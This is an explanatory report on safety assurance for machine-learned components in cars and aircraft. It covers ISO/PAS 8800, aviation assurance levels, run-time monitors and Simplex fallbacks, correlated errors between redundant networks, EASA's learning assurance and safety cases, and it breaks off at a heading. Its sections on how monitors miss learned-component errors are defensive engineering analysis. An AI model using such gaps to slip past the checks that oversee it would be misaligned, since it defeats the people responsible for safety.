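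Carmakers already have a publicly available specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, explains that the specification covers the AI system and its models, and that carmakers use it together with ISO 26262 and, for systems with complex sensors such as cameras, ISO 21448. Carmakers first decide where ISO 26262 still applies, then give the AI system its own safety requirements.

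ISO/PAS 8800 also describes the evidence a carmaker needs to argue that the system is safe. British engineers, including former HSE and ONR inspectors, reach a similar position in the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). They say that AI methods differ greatly from those the conventional standards recommend, and that developers will have to close the gap with alternative safety arguments. This seems right, but it gives up much of what made the levels useful, because someone has to judge whether an argument is good enough instead of looking up what ASIL B requires.

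### Two attempts with a runway sign classifier

Aviation researchers have tried the opposite approach, which is to fit a network into the existing rules. They built a classifier that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, describe three versions with different authority:

- One shows the signs to pilots, who still watch the runway and keep full control. Its failures would be minor, so it needs DAL D.
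- One warns the crew or brakes automatically if the aircraft crosses a holding position without clearance. It needs DAL C.
- One supplies signs to a system that taxis the aircraft by itself. It needs DAL B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

For the first version, the researchers treated the trained network as the program's detailed requirements. Level D has no objectives for detailed requirements, so they did not have to trace the weights or measure their test coverage. They wrote ordinary high-level requirements and tested the network against those.

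DAL C requires both, so the researchers used two different networks and a monitor in the second version. Different people built the networks, in different programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. The monitor compares the two answers and marks the output invalid if the networks read different signs or place them too far apart. The researchers argue that this lets each network stay at DAL D while the whole system reaches DAL C.

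They analysed 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the final code, and justified five by the architecture. In their detailed table, however, they justify only four by the architecture. The fifth concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control one another. They say conventional methods could satisfy it, but they did not apply them. A network cannot meet the other four: identifying requirements that arise during design, tracing detailed requirements, covering those requirements with tests, and covering the code.

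The case for DAL C therefore depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. The researchers measured how closely the networks agreed on where signs were, but not how often both were wrong together. Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, but their programs failed together on some inputs. The two networks share a camera, so glare could mislead both. The monitor's tolerance is also loose enough to accept two boxes of equal size that overlap by just under half. The researchers chose this tolerance to keep the output available more than 95% of the time.

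This version is also meant to warn the crew, so if the monitor withholds the output when a warning is needed, the aircraft may cross the holding position without one.

The evidence about performance is also thin. One listing of the project's images contains 552, all from a simulator. Even if a network made no mistakes on them, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that its error rate is below about 1 in 180. The researchers assessed their own compliance and do not claim that any authority approved the system. Their study shows a possible route to DAL C for a network. Europe's aviation regulator is developing separate "learning assurance" for such components.

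### What the National Academies found

The National Academies' 2025 report concludes that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Training minimises average error, so a network that does well on common cases can still do badly on rare ones, and its developers cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. The committee wants developers to redesign components to maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

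A car might need to recognise when fog has taken it outside its operational domain, or when it faces an object unlike anything in its training data, and this ability is hard to verify before release. The detectors for both are usually learned components themselves, and they make errors too. Developers can test them on held-out examples, but the results are valid only if those examples resemble the surprises the car will meet, which nobody can check before deployment.

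The committee recommends dividing the operational domain into scenarios and setting a required accuracy for each. A network might have to make far fewer errors when turning right across a pedestrian crossing than on an empty road, because a mistake at the crossing could do more harm. This grades parts of the network's job by severity instead of giving the whole network one level. A separate team should collect its own test data for each scenario and check that the network is not relying on accidental clues such as the snow. Networks should also give uncertainty estimates that match how often they are right, so that a car can slow down when it can't identify an object ahead.

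The committee also expects systems in open environments such as public roads to keep encountering new things, and it wants developers to collect data on them and retrain. This is harder to reconcile with the standards, because retraining, like any other change to the driving software, normally restarts the count of failure-free hours.

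## Can a certified monitor let a less trusted learned component act?

A certified monitor can let a learned component act if unsafe outputs are easy to recognise and there is a safe fallback. The learned component proposes an action, a simpler program checks it against fixed limits, and the fallback takes over if the action would break them. As with the monitored autopilot in aviation, the learned component can have a lower assurance level than the checker and the fallback. The nuclear regulators and Braband and Schäbe suggested such designs for AI that nobody can assure directly.

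*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

### The Simplex design

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 paper that proposed the term "Simplex architecture" and a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. For a million items, the checker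 needs about a million comparisons, while a simple sorting method can need 500 billion.

A controller's commands are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the command would keep the system within its stability margin, and to reject any command that might not. The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle. Its normal controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses simpler control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. The aircraft should always fly within the range where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

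Interest in the design has grown because engineers still can't fully verify realistic learned systems, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the method "run-time assurance". The untrusted part, or "complex function", can be a neural network, a commercial product without the usual aviation paperwork, or even a human pilot. Four other parts surround it:

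- An input manager checks that sensor data are valid and consistent.
- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- A recovery function produces safe commands.
- A switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs.

The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If the complex function is a neural network whose failure could be catastrophic, they need Level A, according to Nagarajan and colleagues.

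ASTM uses two limits. The system stops being safe at the outer one, and the monitor acts at the inner one, early enough for the recovery function to work. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline of a taxiway and is drifting sideways at 1 metre a second. The monitor and brakes take one second to respond, and braking takes another four. The aircraft drifts about 3 metres in that time, so the monitor must act by the time the aircraft is 5 metres off centre. At twice the speed, braking takes eight seconds and the aircraft drifts about 10 metres, so no inner limit would be early enough.

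Designers must therefore work out where the monitor can detect a problem and where the recovery function can fix it. They may use the system only where both are true, so in this example the aircraft may not taxi at the higher speed.

ASTM expects the method to make the complex function easier to update after certification, since the safety argument depends mainly on the parts around it. This would ease the conflict between retraining a network and keeping its evidence valid. But a retrained network can make new kinds of mistakes, so developers still need to check that the monitor catches them.

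Engineers can gather evidence about a simple monitor that they can't gather about a neural network. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on NASA drones that warned of dangerous changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers had a mathematical proof that the monitors' code was correct. They also ran randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. The proof and the tests don't show that the monitors' rules covered every dangerous situation.

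### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the project site Assured Autonomy. A neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate.

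Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline by conventional methods. The preferred monitor used GPS. If GPS was unavailable or less accurate, a second detected the painted line with ordinary image processing, and if neither worked, a third calculated the position from the aircraft's accelerations. One program chose the monitor with the most confident estimate. Another used that estimate to issue a normal, slow or halt command, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

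The engineers wrote formal specifications for the program that chose the monitor and the program that issued the commands, then generated both programs from them with a proof of correctness. They deliberately trained the network badly to see whether the monitors would compensate. They trained one version only on morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

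The demonstration shows that the design can contain a bad network, but Cofer doesn't report how many runs, missed errors or false alarms there were. The vision monitor and the network both rely on camera images, so glare could mislead both. The GPS and inertial monitors don't have that weakness.

### A pedestrian detector that calls people statues

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a neural network that detects pedestrians for a simulated car. Once the network had classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, their rule required it to keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's computing time.

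In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the safety requirement 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of the caught failures, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor detected that a tracked pedestrian had disappeared.

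In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a rule that the network must not classify a pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor can apply that rule on the road only if it has already identified the object as a pedestrian, which is the network's job. The rule may be useful in a simulator, where each object's true class is known, but it doesn't solve the problem in a car.

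The test included only 31 failures, so the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as about 1 in 5. The test measured whether the monitor noticed failures, not whether the car then avoided a crash.

### How much a monitor reduces the failure rate

Suppose a component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1 error in 10,000. If the misses are independent of the errors, an error gets through at a rate of:

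10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ an hour, or once in 10 million hours

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is the aviation limit for a hazardous failure and the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The component's own error rate is 100 times the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level.

If 1% of the component's errors happen in conditions that also defeat the monitor, such as fog that blinds the sensors of both, the combined rate rises to about 10⁻⁵ an hour, 100 times higher. Even a monitor that missed only 1 in a million of the other errors would leave the combined rate at about 10⁻⁵.

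The monitor's miss rate is also hard to establish. By the 3/p rule, a tester needs 30,000 errors caught in a row to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the component errs only once in 1,000 hours, collecting that many errors takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system for a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing the monitor separately saves time only if testers produce errors on purpose, as Cofer's team did with its badly trained networks. The result is then valid only if those errors resemble the ones that will happen in service.

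### When two networks make the same mistakes

A second neural network may be a weak monitor for the first, because the two can make the same mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often image-classifying networks make mistakes together. They varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means their errors are uncorrelated and 1 means they always fail together.

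If each network errs with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both err on the same input is:

P(both err) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two networks each err on 1 image in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both err on 1 image in a million. With a correlation of 0.60 between their errors, both err on about 600 in a million, so the second network misses 60% of the first one's errors. An error by the component in the earlier example would get past such a monitor about once in 1,700 hours instead of once in 10 million.

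The experiments used small academic image collections, so the correlation may be different for rare errors in a car or an aircraft. But even a weaker correlation matters. In an example in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two parts that each fail 5% of the time have a correlation of 0.298, which makes joint failure 6.7 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. The same correlation has a larger relative effect when the parts are more reliable. If each failed only 0.1% of the time, joint failure would be about 300 times as likely as under independence.

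Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors worked better, but still did not match independent networks.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar pattern when they trained different kinds of model on the same data. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common type for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. The samples were small, and the researchers did not try to make the models accurate. But both studies suggest that a monitor should work on a different principle from the component it checks. For example, a GPS check would suit a camera network better than a second camera network would.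 After Knight and Leveson's experiment, the National Research Council also recommended using different principles for reactor shutdown.

The cause of an error can also impair the fallback. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a slippery road impairs a car's steering and braking, so the car may not stop in time when the fallback brakes.

### What needless fallbacks cost

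A monitor with tight limits catches more errors but also interrupts the component when nothing is wrong. Suppose the monitor on a taxiing aircraft orders a needless halt once in 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of these halts leads to a collision because the aircraft is blocking a runway. Needless halts would then cause a collision about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the errors that the monitor misses in the earlier example.

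ASTM therefore tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. Showing that the rate is low enough is difficult. Yang and Wang calculate that their 100 scenarios without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if each scenario counted as one trip, a taxi making 20 trips a day would brake needlessly about five times a week. Before deploying a monitor, developers can estimate how often it will interfere. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* does this for an aircraft-taxiing network, using data on how often the network makes each kind of mistake.

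Another way to reduce the downside of intervening is to do it gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a modified F-16 with a system that mixes the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre. The backup has no influence in normal flight and gains influence as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, area and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The system was supervising a human, not a neural network. Fourteen successes support only the claim that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 5 such scenarios, so confidence in it depends mostly on its mathematical proof and aircraft model.

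### Where the approach works

The table gives illustrative cases:

| Learned component's job | Can a simple monitor recognise an unsafe output? | Is there a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a water heater's temperature | Yes, by comparing it with a fixed limit | Yes, shut off the gas |
| Steer an aircraft along a taxiway | Yes, if GPS or another independent position is available | Usually, stop, though not on a runway in use |
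| Detect pedestrians for a car's brakes | Only some errors, such as a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes | Usually, slow down or stop |
| Fly an aircraft that needs constant control | Often, by predicting whether it will stay within its limits | Only if another controller can take over |

The first two are good uses of a monitor. In the third, recognising every error is as hard as the original task, so the network still needs strong evidence. Cofer raised this problem too, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

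In the fourth case, nobody can simply switch the system off, so the fallback must be able to fly the aircraft. Traditionally, the fallback needs its own proof of safety in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof, so the fallback could itself be a neural network. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Safety then depends mostly on the checks, which must correctly predict how the aircraft will move.

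Even where both conditions hold, the monitor enforces only the limits its designers chose. For example, a monitor that checks only a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline would let it follow the centreline of the wrong taxiway. Engineers who want to rely on the monitor should therefore assume that the learned component might take any action within the limits, and check that the worst of these is acceptable.

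## How does Europe's aviation regulator combine AI authority with assurance?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives each learned system two grades. The AI level describes how the system shares authority with its user, and the assurance level reflects how severe a failure would be. Together, the grades determine which objectives developers must meet. For now, EASA does not accept learned components at the strictest assurance levels, however little authority they have.

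The scheme comes from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. The paper previews future rules and is not yet binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. It covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so it excludes networks that keep learning in service.

### Six levels of authority

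EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from the other member of the human-AI team. It divides three main levels into six. The examples for 1A and 3B are illustrative, and the others are EASA's own:

| AI level | What the system does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A display predicts how fast a nearby aircraft will climb |
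| 1B, assistance | Helps the person choose | Full | The system suggests a radio frequency, and the pilot accepts or changes it |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts, and sometimes decides, under the person's direction | Full | The system sets the aircraft up for landing after the pilot decides to approach |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks | Partial | A virtual co-pilot talks with the pilot and agrees who does what |
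| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person on call | Limited, after an alert | An operator watches a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | A drone inspects power lines with nobody watching |

A Level 2 system can decide to continue an automatic landing, but the pilot can still abort it, so EASA considers the pilot to have full authority at Level 2A. At Level 3A, the operator may override the system only when safety requires it.

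The definition depends on approval, so it misses some ways a system can influence the outcome. Suppose a route-planning tool finds 40 possible diversions and shows the pilot three. The pilot has full authority over those three, but the tool has already rejected the other 37, one of which may have been the safest. EASA still classifies such a tool as 1B.

The AI level also leaves out how much a system controls. EASA calls the full list of tasks a system may take on its "allocation scheme". A system that manages altitude, for example, might have access to the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot but nothing else. The tasks it holds at a given moment are its "allocation pattern". Designers set this pattern in advance at level 2A, while at level 2B it can change during the flight. A 2B system that controls only speed has the same AI level as one that can control the whole aircraft, and the difference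 between them appears only in the assurance level.

Under EASA's description, a person has full authority only if they can actively monitor the system, check every decision and intervene in every action. The 737 MAX pilots had switches that could stop MCAS, but most had never heard of it and so could not monitor it. A learned system that worked the same way would not fit Level 2A, even if its designers intended it to. When developers are unsure which level applies, EASA tells them to assume the higher one.

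### Why the AI level stays the same in flight

EASA bases a system's AI level on the most the system can ever do, so the level stays the same when the automation mode changes during a flight. A pilot may switch an autopilot on or off, for example, or a system may drop to a simpler mode after a fault. A system that only makes suggestions in cruise but can fly the approach itself is at 2A for the whole flight.

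This is because the level helps to decide which development work a system needs, and developers have to finish that work before the aircraft flies. They can't go back and run more tests when the pilot selects a mode with more authority.

EASA also warns developers not to grade small internal functions separately. Suppose a system cleans up camera images before it suggests a runway. No pilot oversees the cleaning, so if it were graded separately it would look like unsupervised automation. But the system as a whole helps the pilot choose a runway, so the correct level is 1B. The rule is sensible, but it leaves developers room to describe a task so broadly that the description hides a decision the system makes alone.

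### How the two grades select the objectives

The concept paper ends with a table of 130 objectives, of which 63 concern how developers build and check the learned component and 44 concern the people who use it. Some objectives apply from AI level 1A upwards, and others only from 1B, 2A or 2B. The assurance level determines whether developers must meet an applicable objective and have someone independent check it, must meet it without that check, or may choose whether to meet it.

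EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of how critical the system is, and notes that even a 1A system could be safety-critical. Two invented systems show why:

| | Fog landing display | Cabin assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Estimates the height above the runway from camera images and shows it to pilots who can't see the ground | Talks with the crew and shares control of cabin lighting and temperature |
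| AI level | 1A | 2B |
| Worst failure | The pilots fly into the ground | The crew has slightly more work |
| Assurance level | DAL A | DAL D |
| Hardest evidence to get | That the height is right | That the crew and the system always know who is doing what |

Under Issue 02, EASA would reject the display but could consider the assistant, even though the assistant has far more authority. The display cannot move anything on the aircraft, but the pilots have nothing to check it against. The assistant's mistakes are only a nuisance because a separate cut-out keeps the temperature within safe limits.

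The two AI levels require different kinds of work. A system that can reassign tasks in flight needs a reliable way to tell the crew about the change, an objective that would make no sense for the display. If the assistant takes spoken commands and the cabin becomes too noisy, EASA requires the system to offer another channel and confirm to the crew that it is working. A mute button is not sufficient.

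However, the two grades are less independent than this example suggests. Severity in aviation depends partly on whether the crew can cope, so a system that takes over a crew task often moves up a class. The runway sign classifier moved up from DAL D as it gained authority, although it was still reading signs.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. An AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. Reliance is a better measure of the fog display's danger than authority, since the pilots depend on the display completely although it decides nothing.

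### Learning assurance, step by step

Developers can't trace requirements to a network's weights, so EASA keeps requirements-based development for the system as a whole and adds "learning assurance" for the learned part, such as a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach. Learning assurance is meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component performs well enough on data it wasn't trained on.

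Developers first define the operational domain of the whole system, such as daytime approaches in visibility above 5 km. They then define a more detailed operational design domain for the learned part, with ranges for parameters such as distance to the runway, camera angle and the height of the sun. EASA wants them to record how these parameters depend on each other, since the camera sees the runway at different angles from 5 km and from 500 metres.

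Developers write quality requirements for the data, collect images that cover the operational design domain, and check the labels. They divide the images into three sets for training the network, comparing versions during training, and testing the result. These sets must meet the requirements for independence. If frames from one approach were in both the training and test sets, the test would overstate the network's performance because the network would have been trained on nearly identical images.

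**Generalisation bounds.** A network usually makes more errors on new images than on those it trained on. EASA asks for a numerical limit on this gap, which developers can derive from the complexity of the model or from tests on separate data. A simple version of the second method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. With 95% confidence and n independent test images:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

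If the network gets 1% of 10,000 images wrong, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so developers can claim an error rate of at most 2.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 million images. Other formulas give tighter bounds when errors are rare. By the 3/p rule, 10,000 images without an error support a claimed error rate of at most 0.03%. That is still far above the rates aviation allows for its most critical functions.

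These limits also apply only to the average error rate. Suppose 2% of approaches happen at dusk and the network errs on half of them and nowhere else. Its average error rate is an acceptable-sounding 1%, even though it is too unreliable to use at dusk. EASA therefore tells developers to look for parts of the operational design domain where errors cluster, and to restrict the system's use or add safeguards there.

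Developers check that the learning algorithm is stable, since a small change in the training images should not produce a very different network. They then check that the trained network is stable throughout the operational design domain, since a slightly brighter image should not change its estimate of the runway's position much. Finally, they test the network's robustness in adverse conditions, which for a camera could include glare or a dirty lens.

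**Installation.** Developers often compress a network to fit it on the aircraft's computer, and this can change its outputs. They therefore repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the version that will fly, and assess any differences between the computers used for training and for testing.

During operation, the system monitors whether its inputs are still within the operational design domain and whether its outputs and confidence are within their limits. EASA acknowledges that checking inputs is fairly simple for a few sensor readings and much harder for images. The company also records data in service to check whether its assumptions still hold.

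The results of these steps go into the aircraft's safety assessment. Software normally gets no failure rate, but when the assessment has to be quantitative, EASA wants a cautious estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur in a learned component. Developers can then count the effect of conventional software that filters the network's output, for example by rejecting a detected runway position that jumps sideways between two frames. EASA concedes in a footnote that connecting machine learning statistics to safety analysis is challenging and needs further study.

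Under learning assurance, most of the evidence comes from the data rather than the code, which seems right for a neural network. Its weakness is that it depends on the developers' description of the operating conditions. If they never thought of closed runways marked with painted crosses, their data could meet every requirement without including any. DO-178C has the same weakness when the requirements are bad.

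### Which levels are closed to learned components

EASA limits the assurance level at which it will initially accept learned components. Air traffic control equipment on the ground uses other scales, software assurance levels (SWAL) and assurance levels (AL), and EASA's table of objectives lines them up with the DALs. The limits for supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, are as follows:

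| Aircraft | Ground, SWAL | Ground, AL | Will EASA initially accept a learned component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL A | SWAL 1 | AL 1 | No |
| DAL B | None | AL 2 | No |
| DAL C | SWAL 2 | AL 3 | Yes at DAL C, no at SWAL 2 or AL 3 |
| None | SWAL 3 | AL 4 | Yes |
| DAL D | SWAL 4 | AL 5 | Yes |

For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, EASA will accept only the last row.

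The table's third row treats DAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3 as equivalent, yet EASA could accept a network at that level in an aircraft but would consider it too critical for a control centre. The concept paper gives no reason for this. Either the scales match only roughly, or EASA wants to be more careful on the ground, where one system can affect many aircraft at once.

EASA says it set the limits because experience with its guidance is lacking and there are no accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. It plans to revisit the limits, so it has not ruled out learned components ever reaching DAL A.

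The line between DAL B and DAL C is also close to the limit of what testing can show. A major failure, which leads to DAL C, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/r rule, a manufacturer needs 300,000 hours without such a failure to support that figure, and 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would log that many in a year. A hazardous failure, which leads to DAL B, must be 100 times rarer, so the same fleet would need a century. EASA does not use this argument, but it is a good reason to be slow to move the line.

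EASA also rules out lowering the level of items inside a learned part of a system. If the two runway sign networks, each at DAL D, belong to one learned part, this rule blocks the researchers' claim to DAL C. The researchers could try to treat the networks as separate parts, because EASA lets the safety analysis give separate parts different levels. But EASA expects developers who rely on redundancy to check that the errors are uncorrelated, which the researchers did not do.

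The ban still seems to allow a conventional monitor and fallback outside the learned part, which could let a network at DAL C contribute to a DAL A function.

### What extra protection can make up for

EASA accepts that developers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. They may then add what it calls safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup or a way for the crew to turn the function off if its errors distract them. EASA thinks a system is more likely to need such protection the higher its AI level and the more critical the component.

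The extra protection can make up for only two kinds of gap:

| Gap | Can extra protection make up for it? |
|---|---|
| Developers can't fully show that the network is stable or generalises well | Yes |
| Developers can't fully explain how the network reaches its outputs | Yes |
| The description of the system, its users and its operating conditions is incomplete | No |
| The safety assessment is incomplete | No |
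| The security or ethics assessment is incomplete | No |

This division makes sense. Even if developers can't prove that the runway network is stable, a GPS check can still catch a runway that the network puts in the wrong place. But developers who skipped the safety assessment don't know which errors are dangerous, so they have no basis for deciding what the monitor should look for. The safety assessment also covers the monitor, which may have to be independent of the network.

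### From a concept paper to rules

Since 2024, EASA has been working to turn the concept paper into regulation. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02 and list more than a dozen regulations to amend, from aircraft design to pilot licensing. EASA plans to write one general framework and then adapt it to each part of aviation.

EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026), a trade-press article, the consultation was due to close in February 2026. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September account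 of its recent work does not list one.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations where the responsible person is elsewhere or nobody is present. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. By September, EASA was also describing a Level 0 for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

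Manufacturers will also need a detailed industry standard. A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE has been working on one since 2019. The standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, gives guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee took comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). An August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, and EUROCAE has listed the standard as a draft with the same target. Companion reports on human factors and security are targeted for December 2026, and one on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is targeted for June 2027 (EUROCAE).

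The committee gave that presentation at a technical exchange meeting on AI held by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). European and American manufacturers already use the same guide to aircraft development, SAE's ARP4754B, which also has a EUROCAE number. If EASA and the FAA both accept the new standard, a manufacturer could use one method for both regulators. The two agencies could still disagree about the assurance levels at which to allow learned components.

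EASA said in its AI Roadmap 2.0, published in May 2023, that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. In Issue 02, EASA expects the existing certification rules to be enough for Levels 1A to 2A. It expects Level 2B to need new guidance and possibly changes to the specifications, because the pilot gives up part of the authority.

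Level 3 also raises the question of who is responsible for a decision, which more evidence about the network would not answer. At Levels 1 and 2, the person using the system remains accountable for the operation, as today. EASA's September 2026 paper still lists responsibility for decisions under advanced automation among the questions that regulators should put to applicants.

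## Are safety cases a better basis than fixed levels for autonomous products?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For self-driving vehicles, it is a better basis for approval than a fixed level alone, because no committee can yet list the work that would make a machine-learned driving system safe. The main danger is that a developer can write a convincing case for an unsafe product. Levels can reduce that danger by fixing in advance how strong the evidence for each claim must be.

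A prescriptive rule specifies the work developers must do. DO-178C, for example, requires decision coverage for Level B software. A goal-based rule specifies a result and leaves the developer to show that the product achieves it. Real standards mix the two, and ISO 26262 requires a safety case among its other documents. In practice, a committee decides what is enough under a prescriptive rule before anyone builds the product, while under a goal-based rule the developer proposes what is enough and an assessor accepts or refuses it.

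Prescriptive rules are easier to check, and committees can write the lessons of old accidents into them. But the rules work badly for products that their authors did not foresee. For example, a neural network cannot satisfy a rule that code must be traced to requirements, however safe the network is.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The nuclear inspectorate still relied on a safety case when it reviewed the protection software at Sizewell B. The method has since spread to healthcare, high-rise building safety and cars with machine-learned components.

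Developers often draw a safety case as a diagram that breaks each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) treats making this argument as separate from collecting the evidence. Test reports become a safety case only when someone explains how they together show that no unreasonable risk remains.

### A driverless shuttle at a crossing

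An invented shuttle runs through a hospital campus at 20 km/h and passes over one pedestrian crossing. It takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, because some passengers stand. It therefore needs about 8 metres to stop. One branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle stops before it reaches anyone on the crossing |
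| Argument | It needs 8 metres to stop, and its neural network detects people from 30 metres away |
| Evidence | Brake tests, and 3,000 approaches with a person on the crossing and no missed detections |
| Attempted rebuttal | A child steps out from behind a parked van, 4 metres in front of the shuttle |

The rebuttal succeeds. Every piece of evidence is true, but a network that detects people from 30 metres can't detect someone behind a van. The developer could slow the shuttle to 10 km/h near the crossing, which cuts the stopping distance to under 3 metres, or ask the hospital to ban parking there. Either change repairs the argument, and the first does so by reducing the shuttle's authority.

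A second rebuttal is that 3,000 clean approaches are too few. By the 3/p rule, they show only that the network misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. If the shuttle meets someone on the crossing 50 times a day, it could still miss one every 20 days. Supporting a claim of one miss in ten years would take about 550,000 clean approaches. A cheaper way to answer the rebuttal is to add a separate laser sensor that stops the shuttle for any object in its path, whether or not the network recognises it as a person.

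A certificate that the shuttle's software met a particular level would not have exposed either problem. The diagram gives a critic a specific statement to challenge, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the van.

### What UL 4600 requires

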